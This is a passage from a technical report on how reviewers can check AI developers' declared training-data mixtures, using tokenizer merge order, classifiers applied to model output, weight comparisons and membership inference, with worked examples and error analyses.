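| Pair | Occurrences per thousand bytes of English | Occurrences per thousand bytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | 40 |
| R | 20 | 8 |

The tokenizer merged P first, so P was at least as frequent as Q:

30*a* + 5(1 − *a*) ≥ *a* + 40(1 − *a*).

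This simplifies to 64*a* ≥ 35, so *a* is at least 35/64, or about 0.55. The tokenizer merged Q next, ahead of R. If the first merge didn't change the counts for Q and R, then

*a* + 40(1 − *a*) ≥ 20*a* + 8(1 − *a*),

which simplifies to 51*a* ≤ 32, so *a* is at most 32/51, or about 0.63. Two merges have narrowed the share of English to between 55% and 63%, and a real tokenizer supplies thousands more.

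With *n* categories, the reviewer looks for shares *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that are not negative and add up to 1. If *m* is the pair merged at some step, and cᵢ(*p*) is the frequency of pair *p* in category *i* at that step, then for every rival pair *p*

*a*₁c₁(*m*) + … + *a*ₙcₙ(*m*) ≥ *a*₁c₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙcₙ(*p*).

The reviewer's samples always differ from the developer's text, so some of these inequalities will conflict. If a later merge in the example required English to be at least 64%, no share could satisfy all three conditions. But at 64%, Q would fall short of R by only about 0.6 occurrences per thousand bytes. Hayase and colleagues allow for such shortfalls by adding two slack variables to the left side of each inequality, one for the merge and one for the rival pair. They then choose the shares that minimize the total slack.

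This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The full program can have tens of billions of inequalities, so the researchers start from equal shares, find the inequalities that these violate, and solve the program using only those. They repeat this until the solution satisfies every inequality. Difficult cases take up to a day on ordinary processors.

### Tests on known mixtures

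To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each setting. Each tokenizer was trained on 10 GB of text, with randomly chosen shares for between 5 and 112 categories. To count pairs, they used up to 1 GB of sample text per category from the same datasets. They reported the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. The table shows their averages converted into a typical error in percentage points.

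| Categories | Typical error | Typical error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 languages | 0.02 | 20 |
| 112 languages | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 | 20 |
| 30 programming languages | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 5 source types (web, books, code, papers, Wikipedia) | 1.3 | 20 |

Source types are the hardest to separate because English books, web pages and encyclopaedia articles share most of their vocabulary. If a pair is about equally common in books and on web pages, its position in the merge list gives almost no information about their shares. Natural languages are easier to separate because their common pairs are very different. Programming languages fall in between, since many use the same brackets, indentation and English variable names.

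Declarations usually list source types. If an encyclopaedia has a declared weight of 1%, a typical error of 1.3 points would be larger than its entire share, and that error comes from tests that were close to ideal.

In practice, a reviewer doesn't have samples from the developer's own datasets. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia text to estimate the shares of ten languages in the web text that tokenizers were trained on, the typical error rose from 0.015 points to 1.7. More sample text improved the estimates up to a point, then made them worse.

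The method needs a good sample of the text inside each category, which is a serious limitation for an audit because that text depends on sources and filters that the developer has withheld. The reviewer can also lack any sample for some categories. When the researchers left out up to 50 of the 112 languages, the estimates became less accurate but remained much better than guessing. A reviewer may have nothing comparable to a developer's synthetic text, and the program will then have to attribute that text's pairs to other categories.

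Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, tested the method on the released tokenizer of SmolLM, a small open model with a known training mixture of 87.30% educational web pages, 11.11% synthetic text and 1.59% Python code. They compared Hayase and colleagues' method with their own, which estimates each token's frequency from its position in the vocabulary. This relies on the relationship between position and frequency being similar across very different texts. Their method then divides each token's frequency among the categories according to how often the token appears in samples of each, and adds up the shares for each category.

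On SmolLM, the average relative error was 9.1% for the older method and about 6% for the new one. The gap was wider for tokenizers trained on equal parts of four categories. For languages, the errors were 9.1% and about 3%, and for source types they were 15.1% and about 5%. The older method strongly overestimated the share of web text. Relative errors aren't directly comparable with the percentage points above, but source types were again harder to estimate than languages.

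### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues also applied their method to tokenizers released by 2024. The table shows a selection of their estimates, with some totals calculated from their detailed results.

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 62.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.2% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| LLaMA | 49.1% | 19.2% | 31.7% |
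| Mistral NeMo | 35.1% | 18.3% | 46.6% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8% | 57.5% | 3.7% |

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but they fit much of what developers had said. OpenAI announced GPT-4o as more multilingual than its predecessors, and the estimates give 68 languages a share of at least 0.1% each. GPT-2's training data consisted of English web pages linked from Reddit, and the method found almost only English.

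The estimates for source types are harder to believe. The method attributed 15.4% of GPT-2's tokenizer data to books, which OpenAI had not deliberately included, though it found some in its web data. Across all the tokenizers, the estimated share of books ranged from 7% to 26%. Hayase and colleagues suggest that developers may favour books because their vocabulary is more standard than that of web pages. The method may instead misclassify well-edited web pages as books.

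### The gap between tokenizer data and model data

These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. LLaMA is a useful test because Touvron and colleagues reported its training mixture, with 82% web pages and 4.5% books. The estimates for its tokenizer's text were 11.3% web pages and 23.1% books.

Errors in the method might explain part of that difference. LLaMA's tokenizer merges characters instead of bytes, and in tests on ten languages this raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 0.9. But errors of that size can't easily explain the estimate of 31.7% for languages other than English, since the only source that Touvron and colleagues described as multilingual was Wikipedia, at 4.5%. Hayase and colleagues concluded that Meta had probably trained the tokenizer on a different mixture.

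Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, list LLaMA's tokenizer among several that developers trained on their models' pre-training data. Both accounts could be right if Meta used the same sources for the tokenizer and the model but in different proportions. A reviewer who used the tokenizer estimates to test Meta's published weights would then wrongly accuse the company of misreporting them.

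*Beyond Text Compression* (2025) describes a broad consensus that a model and its tokenizer should ideally be trained on the same distribution of text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared tokenizers trained on different selections of Arabic text and found better results when the selection was closer to the data used for the model's further training. But the comparison also shows that developers can choose tokenizer data separately, and they may want a tokenizer to handle rare languages or code efficiently even when these make up little of the training mixture.

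Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer instead of training a new one. OpenAI reused GPT-2's for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5's for GPT-4. According to *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for later models, including o3 and GPT-5. A mixture estimate based on the tokenizer would therefore be the same for GPT-4o and GPT-5, however much OpenAI had changed the training mixture.

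Developers also borrow tokenizers from each other and rarely explain why. Ai2's first OLMo used the tokenizer from another group's GPT-NeoX model. For Llama 3, Meta copied the 100,000 merges in GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 48.5% of the text used to learn the added merges was in languages other than English. Meta had reported only that such text made up more than 5% of the model's training data.

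Researchers call a token under-trained if it is in the vocabulary but almost absent from the model's training data. Such tokens are evidence that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that more than 40% of the long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary referred to pornography or online gambling. When they asked GPT-4o to repeat tokens they considered junk, including some from this group, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 96% for ordinary Chinese tokens.

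They suspect that the model read these phrases in pre-training but not in later stages. OpenAI could also have filtered out many of the pages after building the tokenizer. The vocabulary alone doesn't show whether it did, so a reviewer who finds such tokens shouldn't assume the developer failed to filter the model's data.

A tokenizer and a model can be trained on different mixtures even when both start from the same text. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the software that packed documents into training sequences discarded between 30% and 44% of the text drawn for training, and the losses varied by language and tokenizer. Chinese made up a 38% larger share of the training bytes than of the text drawn with one tokenizer, while the share of Tamil was 41% smaller with a tokenizer trained only on English.

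### How a developer could mislead the method

Training a tokenizer on 10 GB of text took Hayase and colleagues about ten minutes. A dishonest developer could quickly train one on text mixed as declared, then train the model on something else. The mismatch might reduce the model's efficiency or performance, but the linear program's estimate would still match the declared mixture.

A developer could also withhold the order of the merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that a tokenizer can work without its merge list. But Hayase and colleagues could reconstruct the list if the tokens were numbered in the order the algorithm created them, so the developer would have to renumber the tokens too. Rearranging the merges after training is less effective, because most rearrangements would damage the tokenizer and the method can be adapted to the rest.

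Tokenizers created before Hayase and colleagues published the method are less likely to be disguised, because their developers had little reason to expect this kind of analysis. These tokenizers are also more likely to belong to old models.

### Comparing the estimate with the declaration

Before comparing the declared weights with the tokenizer-based estimate, a reviewer has to convert them from tokens to bytes. If code averages 3 bytes per token and everything else averages 4, a declared weight of 15% for code would be about 12% of the bytes. The reviewer can measure the actual averages by running the published tokenizer on sample text.

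If the method then estimated 40% code, the gap would be far larger than the errors in most of the tests, so the reviewer could be fairly confident that the tokenizer's training text contained much more code than the declared mixture. The model's own training data might still match the declaration, because the developer might have used someone else's tokenizer or deliberately given code extra weight when building one.

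The mismatch would be stronger evidence if the developer had also stated that it built the tokenizer from a random sample of the pre-training data, because it would then suggest that at least one of the two statements was false. Before running the method, reviewers should therefore ask what text the developer used for the tokenizer, and in what proportions.

A gap of a few percentage points between web pages and books would mean very little, given the errors for source types. The method also can't distinguish between stages of training, because a model normally uses the same tokenizer throughout. A developer could add a large amount of code in mid-training without changing the tokenizer's merges.

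Merge order is also unreliable for detecting small amounts of text. When Tong and colleagues used it to test whether a tokenizer's training data had included a particular website, the results were no better than chance. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain that merge order mostly reflects the corpus as a whole, while the evidence of a single dataset is in the rare tokens that dataset helped to create.

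A close match between the estimate and the declaration would be weak evidence that the declaration is true. An honest developer with a well-matched tokenizer would produce such a match, but a dishonest developer could too. To test the declared weights more directly, a reviewer has to examine the trained model, for example by estimating the mixture from text it generates.

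## Estimating the mixture from the model's output and weights

Without a prompt, a base model tends to produce the kinds of text in its training data. If 15% of that data was code, roughly 15% of its output should be code. A reviewer can therefore generate thousands of samples, sort them into the declared categories and compare each category's share with its declared weight.

### Counting and correcting

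*LLMSurgeon* (May 2026) presents the most developed version of this approach. Luo, Cui and colleagues first train a classifier on 5,000 documents from each category of a public dataset. They then give the model prompts chosen to avoid steering it towards any subject or style. The classifier estimates the probability that each output belongs to each category, and averaging these probabilities over the outputs gives a first estimate of the mixture.

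This estimate is biased because the classifier confuses some categories more often than others. To measure the bias, Luo and colleagues run the classifier on documents whose categories they know. They record the results in a confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier gives each label to text from each true category.

Suppose a model writes only web pages and code. The classifier labels 90% of genuine web pages as web, but it also labels 20% of genuine code as web. It labels 76% of the model's output as web. If *w* is the true share of web pages in the output, then

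0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.76.

This simplifies to 0.7*w* = 0.56, so *w* is 80%, and the raw count was four points too low.

With *n* categories there is one equation for each label *j*:

*p*ⱼ = *π*₁C₁ⱼ + *π*₂C₂ⱼ + … + *π*ₙCₙⱼ.

Here *p*ⱼ is the average probability the classifier gave to label *j*, Cᵢⱼ is the average probability it gives to label *j* for text from category *i*, and the *π*'s are the unknown shares. Real data rarely satisfies every equation exactly, so Luo and colleagues choose the shares that minimize the squared error, requiring them to be non-negative and add up to 1.

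The correction becomes unstable when the classifier can barely tell two categories apart. Suppose it labels 55% of web pages and 50% of code as web. If web pages make up 80% of the output, it will label 54% of the output as web. A count of 53% would give an estimate of 60%, and a count of 55% would give 100%. Each point of error in the count changes the estimate by 20 points, compared with about 1.4 points in the first example. With 2,500 samples, chance would typically move the count by about one point. More samples would reduce that error, but not the error from a slightly wrong confusion matrix.

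### What the correction assumes

Luo and colleagues measure the confusion matrix on existing documents and apply it to text written by a model. This assumes label shift, meaning that category shares can differ between two collections but the text within each category looks the same. For example, the classifier must mislabel code as web pages at the same rate whether the code comes from the model or the public dataset.

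That could fail because models write differently from people, or because the developer's code differs from the public dataset's code. Luo and colleagues largely avoided the second problem in their more detailed tests by training the classifier on the same dataset as the model they were examining, either the Pile, an open dataset, or The Stack, a code dataset. A reviewer can't do this when the model's sources are undisclosed.

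Label shift also doesn't guarantee that the model's output has the same mixture as its training data. Luo and colleagues treat the two mixtures as separate, and their calculation recovers only the output's. They expect the two to be close when the prompts are neutral.

Even a perfect model could produce a misleading count, because declared weights usually refer to tokens, while this method counts each sample once. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists both tokens and documents for OLMo 2's pre-training data. Scientific papers from the arXiv repository make up 0.53% of the tokens but only 0.13% of the documents, because they are long. Encyclopaedia articles are short, so they make up 0.09% of the tokens and 0.20% of the documents. A model that started new documents in the same proportions as its training data would begin an arXiv paper only about a quarter as often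 as the token weight suggests.

### Results on models with published mixtures

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight open models. They scored it by overlap accuracy, which is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares. A score of 90% means the estimate puts 10% of the mixture in the wrong categories.

| Model | Categories | Overlap accuracy |
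|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6 source types | 95.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 6 source types | 94.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 6 source types | 94.5% |
| Amber | 6 source types | 78.9% |
| Pythia 12B | 17 source types | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 17 source types | 63.2% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 17 source types | 61.9% |
| StarCoder | 87 programming languages | 30.4% |

Accuracy falls quickly as the categories become narrower. With 17 categories, the method estimated that biomedical papers from PubMed Central made up 4.7% of Pythia 12B's data, but the actual share was 16.7%. It estimated 7.5% for descriptions of American medical research grants, which actually made up 0.35%.

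With 87 programming languages, the estimates were close to useless. The method estimated Java's share at 0% when it was 13%, and Python's at 27% when it was 9%. Luo and colleagues point out that the average error per language was only 1.8 percentage points. But the average share of 87 languages is about 1.1%, so estimating zero for every language would have given a smaller average error.

The method also needs categories whose text is clearly different. Luo and colleagues merged Common Crawl and C4 into a single web category for the LLaMA tests because C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl. When they separated the two, overlap accuracy fell from 95.1% to 42.4% for LLaMA 7B and from 94.5% to 19.5% for OLMo 1B. A reviewer therefore can't expect this method to reveal which filtered version of the web a developer used.

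Most of the accuracy on the six source types came from the uncorrected count, which scored 93.4% for LLaMA 7B. Correcting it with the confusion matrix added less than two points for that model and about four for StarCoder, where the classifier made more mistakes.

The choice of prompt mattered much more. Accuracy for OLMo 1B dropped from 94.5% to 22.7% with prompts asking for explanatory writing, but accuracy for Amber rose from 78.9% to 91.5%. Neutral prompts were the most reliable overall. Still, a reviewer with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether it would behave like OLMo 1B or Amber.

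### Comparing the method with a constant guess

Scores of 90% or more are less impressive than they sound because general-purpose models usually train mainly on web pages, so a reviewer could score well without examining the model. The calculation below shows how well a reviewer would score on OLMo 1B by giving the weights that Meta published for LLaMA as the answer for every model.

| Category | Actual share | Constant guess | Difference |
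|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 81.1% | 82.0% | 0.9 |
| Code | 13.4% | 4.5% | 8.9 |
| Encyclopaedia | 0.1% | 4.5% | 4.4 |
| Books | 0.2% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| Scientific papers | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| Questions and answers | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.9 |

The differences add up to 19.6 points, and half of that is 9.8, so the guess has an overlap accuracy of 90.2%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other models with six categories, including two later Ai2 models that Luo and colleagues tested separately. It leaves out LLaMA, for which the guess would be correct by definition.

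| Model | Constant guess | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 90.2% | 94.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Olmo 3 | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Amber | 81.2% | 78.9% |
| Average | 86.7% | 87.2% |

The method wins twice and loses twice, and the averages are almost the same. Olmo 3 is arguably the fairest test, because Luo and colleagues fixed all their choices on earlier models before they examined it, and there the guess did better. (They list slightly different weights for LLaMA from the ones Meta published, but using theirs would change the guess's scores by no more than half a point.)

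Luo and colleagues instead compared their method with techniques adapted from membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data. Most of these techniques were easy to beat, since they scored about 35% on LLaMA 7B, roughly what assigning an equal share to all six categories would have scored.

The estimates do provide information that a constant guess can't. Across the six general-purpose models, the method ranked the shares of code almost correctly, from about 7% for OLMo 2 (actually 2%) to 42% for Amber (actually 23%). It also correctly gave Amber the lowest share of web pages and OLMo 2 the highest. A reviewer could therefore infer that one model probably trained on much more code than another, even though the percentages are unreliable.

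The method estimates the smallest categories poorly. It never put scientific papers above 0.8%, although they made up about 2.5% of the data for both LLaMA models and Amber. For Olmo 3, it put the encyclopaedia at 8.3%, about 200 times its actual share of 0.04%.

### Books that are probably scientific papers

Some of the "actual" shares in these tests also appear to be mislabelled. Luo and colleagues list 1.5% books and 0.3% Stack Exchange for OLMo 2, but the pre-training table from Walsh and colleagues includes neither. The table includes 58.6 billion tokens of academic papers, which are 1.5% of the 3.9 trillion total. The 0.3% matches the share of either of two small mathematical collections. The method's estimate of 2.0% books was therefore counted in its favour even though the pre-training mixture had no books category.

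The same problem probably affects Olmo 3, for which Luo and colleagues list 12.6% books. *Olmo 3* describes the pre-training data as web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other natural text, without mentioning books. Web pages, code, mathematical pages and the encyclopaedia make up 85.6% of that mixture, leaving 14.4%. This is close to the 13.4% that Luo and colleagues list for books and scientific papers combined, so the "books" are almost certainly academic PDFs.

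If those PDFs belong with the scientific papers, the method's score on Olmo 3 falls from 86.4% to 83.0%, and the constant guess's score falls from 88.7% to 85.9%. The method's estimate for scientific papers would be 0.1%, when they made up 13.4% of the data. The encyclopaedia estimate may be inflated partly because the classifier mistook scientific text for encyclopaedia text, since both are factual and formal, but Luo and colleagues don't report which texts it confused.

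Reviewers face the same difficulty with a real declaration. If a developer counts academic PDFs as books and the reviewer's classifier was trained with novels as its examples of books, an accurate declaration could look false. The reviewer needs the developer's definition of each category before running the test.

### Mixtures that a guess would miss

Audits matter most when a developer's mixture is unusual, and a constant guess based on LLaMA would do badly in those cases. Luo and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on a different mixture of seven sources.

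| Training mixture | Share of books | Method | Equal shares | LLaMA's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 2% | 87.5% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Balanced | 20% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 53.0% |
| Book-heavy | 70% | 50.2% | 44.3% | 26.5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published mixtures. On the book-heavy model, the method put about half of the mixture in the wrong categories. Luo and colleagues blame the overlap between the language of books and that of other sources.

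The paper doesn't give its estimate for books, but the score limits what it could have been. An estimate above about 50% would have produced a score higher than 50.2%. An estimate below 20% could not have reached that score, because the other six sources made up only 30% of the mixture. The estimate was therefore between 20% and 50%, while the true share was 70%. For the web-heavy model, similar reasoning puts the estimate for books below 15%. The method could therefore tell the two models apart, even though it underestimated the share of books in the book-heavy model by at least 20 points.

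In another test, Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on about 12 billion tokens each, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens with text from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset used to study toxic output. They added a "toxic" category to the classifier and estimated the toxic shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, respectively.

The estimates rose with the true share of toxic text, but each was two to three percentage points too high. The paper describes the first result as 97.1% accurate, which is 100 minus the error in percentage points. By that measure, an estimate of 0% would have been 95% accurate, because the true share was 5%. It would have been more useful to test a model trained without the toxic dataset, because the method might have reported two or three per cent for that model too. The researchers also chose the dataset in advance, so the test doesn't establish that the method can find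 toxic text from unknown sources.

Luo and colleagues suggest using such estimates to decide which models need closer testing. That seems reasonable, since a false alarm would only lead to some extra testing, but an accusation of misreporting would need stronger evidence.

### Working backwards from the mixing law

An earlier proposal tries to correct for the difference between what a model reads and what it writes. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, start from the data mixing law of Ye, Liu and colleagues, which predicts a model's loss on each category from the mixture weights. If the losses and constants are known, the law can be rearranged as

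tᵢ₁*k*₁ + tᵢ₂*k*₂ + … + tᵢₙ*k*ₙ = log((Lᵢ − cᵢ)/sᵢ).

Each category gives one equation, so a reviewer can usually solve for the weights. In the earlier example of a model trained on code and web pages, the equations were −4.5*k*₁ − 0.5*k*₂ = −1.1 for code and −0.2*k*₁ − 2.0*k*₂ = −1.73 for web pages. Their solution is the original mixture of 15% code and 85% web pages.

Liang and colleagues infer the losses from the model's output instead of measuring them directly. They assume that the share of output in a category equals exp(−L), where L is the expected loss on that category. This assumption is hard to accept. In the example, the losses per token were 1.67 for code and 3.01 for web pages, so 19% of the output would be code and 5% web pages. Those shares don't add up to 100%, and they make code nearly four times as common as web pages. Code has a low loss because it is predictable, which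 doesn't mean that the model writes it more often.

A reviewer who could see the probabilities the model assigns to text could measure the losses and skip this step, but would still lack the constants.

Liang and colleagues had no constants either, so their experiment tested only a raw count. They generated 100,000 samples from MAP-NEO 7B, an open model, and sorted them with a classifier that was more than 90% accurate on real documents. The shares were about right for Common Crawl and code, the largest categories, but wrong for the rest. Some of the samples were jumbles of web formatting and broken sentences that were hard to assign to any category. In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues say this kind of inference is still significantly limited in accuracy and practical use.

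### Evidence in the weights

Reviewers who can download a model could also look for traces of the mixture in its weights. *WARP* (Goyal, Cooper and Sala, July 2026) does this for fine-tuning by comparing a model's weights before and after the extra training.

The researchers create 15 intermediate models by blending the weights of the original and fine-tuned models in different proportions. For each blend, they calculate how the weights would have to change to improve the model's predictions on each of a set of labelled examples from every category. If the changes for one category point strongly towards the fine-tuned model, that category probably made up a large part of the fine-tuning data. A small neural network, trained on other models that the researchers fine-tuned on known mixtures, then converts these measurements into an estimate of each category's share of the data.

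The tests used BERT and GPT-2 Small, two small, old language models, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples at a time. The categories were the labels within a dataset, such as news topics or restaurant review ratings. Across 40 random mixtures for each of four datasets, the average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Goyal and colleagues also report that always guessing equal shares gave an average error of 15.4 points, so the method was much better than guessing for BERT and moderately better for GPT-2. On a dataset with ten topics, however, the error for GPT-2 was 6.4 points, against 6.9 for equal shares.

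Goyal and colleagues did not test this method on pre-training or mid-training. Applying it to a pre-training declaration would be difficult because pre-training starts from random weights, which developers rarely publish, and the weights change far more over trillions of tokens than over 5,000 examples. The method might be easier to adapt to mid-training if a developer released checkpoints from just before and after that stage. But the reviewer would still need sample text resembling the developer's data, and the more accurate version of the method would require many training runs on models of the same size.

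### Why commercial models are harder to test

Luo and colleagues ran all their tests on models that write freely, but the public can usually reach a commercial model only as an assistant. An assistant treats a neutral prompt as a request. It may ask what the user wants, offer advice or produce a list, so its output doesn't resemble a random sample of web pages, books and code. If it writes code in 30% of its replies, that may reflect the conversations used in post-training or the reviewer's prompts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that extensive post-training can stop the output from reflecting the original mixture, and they leave a correction to future work.

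Methods based on weights can't be used on closed models. Goyal and colleagues' method requires both the assistant's weights and the model from before fine-tuning.

Mid-training creates a problem even for base models, because the text they were trained on last may have a disproportionate effect on what they write. Luo and colleagues estimated 12.4% code for Olmo 3, which is between the 7% used in pre-training and the 20% used in mid-training. Mid-training might explain why the estimate is higher than the pre-training share, but ordinary error might too, since the method overestimated code for five of the six general-purpose models.

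A developer could let reviewers generate text from the base model, as it stood at the end of pre-training, through a private interface without revealing the weights or the training documents. Reviewers would need some assurance that this was the model behind the commercial product, and that the developer hadn't fine-tuned it to produce output matching the declaration. Fine-tuning on very little data can change what a model tends to generate, as Baines and colleagues showed in their experiment with trading voyages.

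### How large a false declaration could be exposed

For a base model, a reviewer can estimate how much disagreement to tolerate from the method's errors on honestly described models. For five of the six general-purpose models, Luo and colleagues' estimates were within 11 points of the actual share for web pages and within 6 points for code. For the sixth, Amber, the developers reported 68.5% web pages and 23.3% code, but the method estimated 49.7% and 41.6%. A reviewer who treated a 15-point gap as proof of misreporting would have wrongly accused Amber's developers.

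Suppose a developer declares that 15% of its training data is code. If the estimate is 30%, the declaration could still be honest, because the estimate for Amber had a similar error. An estimate of 50% would be 35 points above the declared share, almost twice the largest error for code in these tests, and would justify demanding the developer's records. A developer that declared 15% but trained on 45% would therefore run a serious risk of exposure, while one that trained on 25% probably would not.

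A declared share of 4% books is harder to check. If the true share were 70%, the method might report only 20% to 50%, as it did for the book-heavy GPT-2 model, but even 20% would cast doubt on the declaration. If the true share were 10% or zero, the estimate would be too imprecise to contradict the declaration.

These limits are based on only a few models, most of them with categories similar to those in the classifier's training data. A reviewer could set better limits for a particular audit by asking the developer for sample documents from each category. The reviewer could use these to train the classifier and measure its confusion matrix, then train several small models, some on the declared mixture and others on plausible false ones, and check whether the method can distinguish them before applying it to the developer's model. The GPT-2 experiments suggest that this is practical, although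 the output of small models may resemble their training data less closely than that of large models.

Even with these improvements, the reviewer would have little chance of checking the declared 1% for the encyclopaedia. For Olmo 3, the method estimated the encyclopaedia share at 8.3% when the true share was 0.04%. A developer could therefore omit its encyclopaedia entirely, or train on it several times more than declared, and the discrepancy would not stand out from the method's ordinary errors.

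## Testing whether a particular dataset was used

Some declarations concern a single source, such as "we used no books from publisher X". Estimates based on a model's output can't test such a claim, because they are unreliable even for a whole category as small as books. But a reviewer who has the publisher's books can measure how the model responds to them. Shen and colleagues consider omissions hard to detect mainly because an investigator doesn't know which texts to test, but here the declaration names the source.

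### Inferring membership from the loss

The simplest form of membership inference measures the model's loss on the text in question. Training lowers the loss on the texts it includes, so an unusually low loss suggests that the developer trained the model on that text.

An unusually low loss is hard to define because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard copyright notice will have a low loss in almost any model, while an experimental poem may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. Many tests therefore compare the model with a reference model, which trained on similar data without the text. If the loss is low in both models, the text is probably predictable. If it is low only in the model under test, the developer may have trained on the text.

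Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five membership inference methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a method scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text left out of it. Guessing gives 0.5. In every category except GitHub code, all five methods scored below 0.6, even on the largest model, with 12 billion parameters.

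One likely reason is that developers usually train on most of their data only about once. A single text changes the model very slightly, and training on billions or trillions of other tokens then changes it again.

The boundary between used and unused text is also blurred. In the Wikipedia and arXiv texts that Duan and colleagues knew were unused, over 30% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. The opposite problem arises when a developer uses an edited copy. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in training texts with a random one, a test based on loss alone no longer flagged any of them.

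### Why early tests seemed to work

Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7. Their "used" texts came from before the model's training cutoff and their "unused" texts from after it, so the two sets also differed in date. Duan and colleagues reproduced these higher AUCs by taking their unused Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later, more than three years after the training articles. The best AUC for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

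Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, showed that such a test can give a false positive. They compared two sets of Wikipedia text, one older and one from after 2023, neither of which was in Pythia's training data. A leading method still labelled the older set as training data, with an AUC of 0.7. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple classifiers could separate training texts from unused texts in published test sets without access to the model.

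### The best results so far

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well membership inference works when the tester has a great deal of computing power. They trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 for each test. For any given text, about half of these models had trained on it and half had not. They then calculated whether the tested model's loss on that text was more like the losses in the first group or the second.

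The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters that trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. It reached 0.75 for a model of 140 million parameters that trained once on a smaller dataset than the rule suggests. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. The test was more successful on repeated data. When a small model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

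How often a reviewer relying on a test would wrongly accuse a developer depends on the test's false-positive rate, the share of unused texts it flags. An AUC doesn't give this rate. The true-positive rate is the share of used texts the test flags. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in an unusually well-controlled experiment.

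They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, replacing about 0.2% of the training sequences with other documents. They paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, then picked one at random from each of the 7,814 pairs. The reference model was Ai2's original, which was trained on the same data in the same order except for the replaced sequences.

Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents in which the model trained once on one of the two. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with its unused partner. The used document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the gains varied so much between documents that the test identified only 3.8% of the used ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model,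 no method identified more than 1.6%.

With a separate threshold for each source, the unadjusted test caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. It caught more of the papers that were used repeatedly in training, with rates of about 14% for those used twice, 41% for those used four times and 79% for those used eight times. These figures are rough, since each is based on only about 100 pairs. Even so, a developer that repeats a small, valued source many times is much more likely to leave detectable traces of it.

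### What 10,000 documents would show

Suppose a reviewer tests 10,000 documents from publisher X with a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 5%, which is within the range that Banaei and colleagues achieved with a nearly ideal reference model.

| Documents the developer used | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
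| 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 300 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

A flag on one document means little unless the reviewer already knows roughly how many documents the developer used. The total is more informative. If the results for different documents are independent, chance would typically move it by only 10 to 22, so the three cases are easy to tell apart. The reviewer can even estimate the fraction of the dataset that the developer used:

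fraction used = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

With 300 flags, this is (3% − 1%) / (5% − 1%), or 50%.

The calculation fails if the false-positive rate is slightly wrong. If it were really 3% for this publisher's books, 10,000 unused documents would also produce about 300 flags, and the reviewer would conclude that an honest developer had used half of them. Testing more documents wouldn't correct this error.

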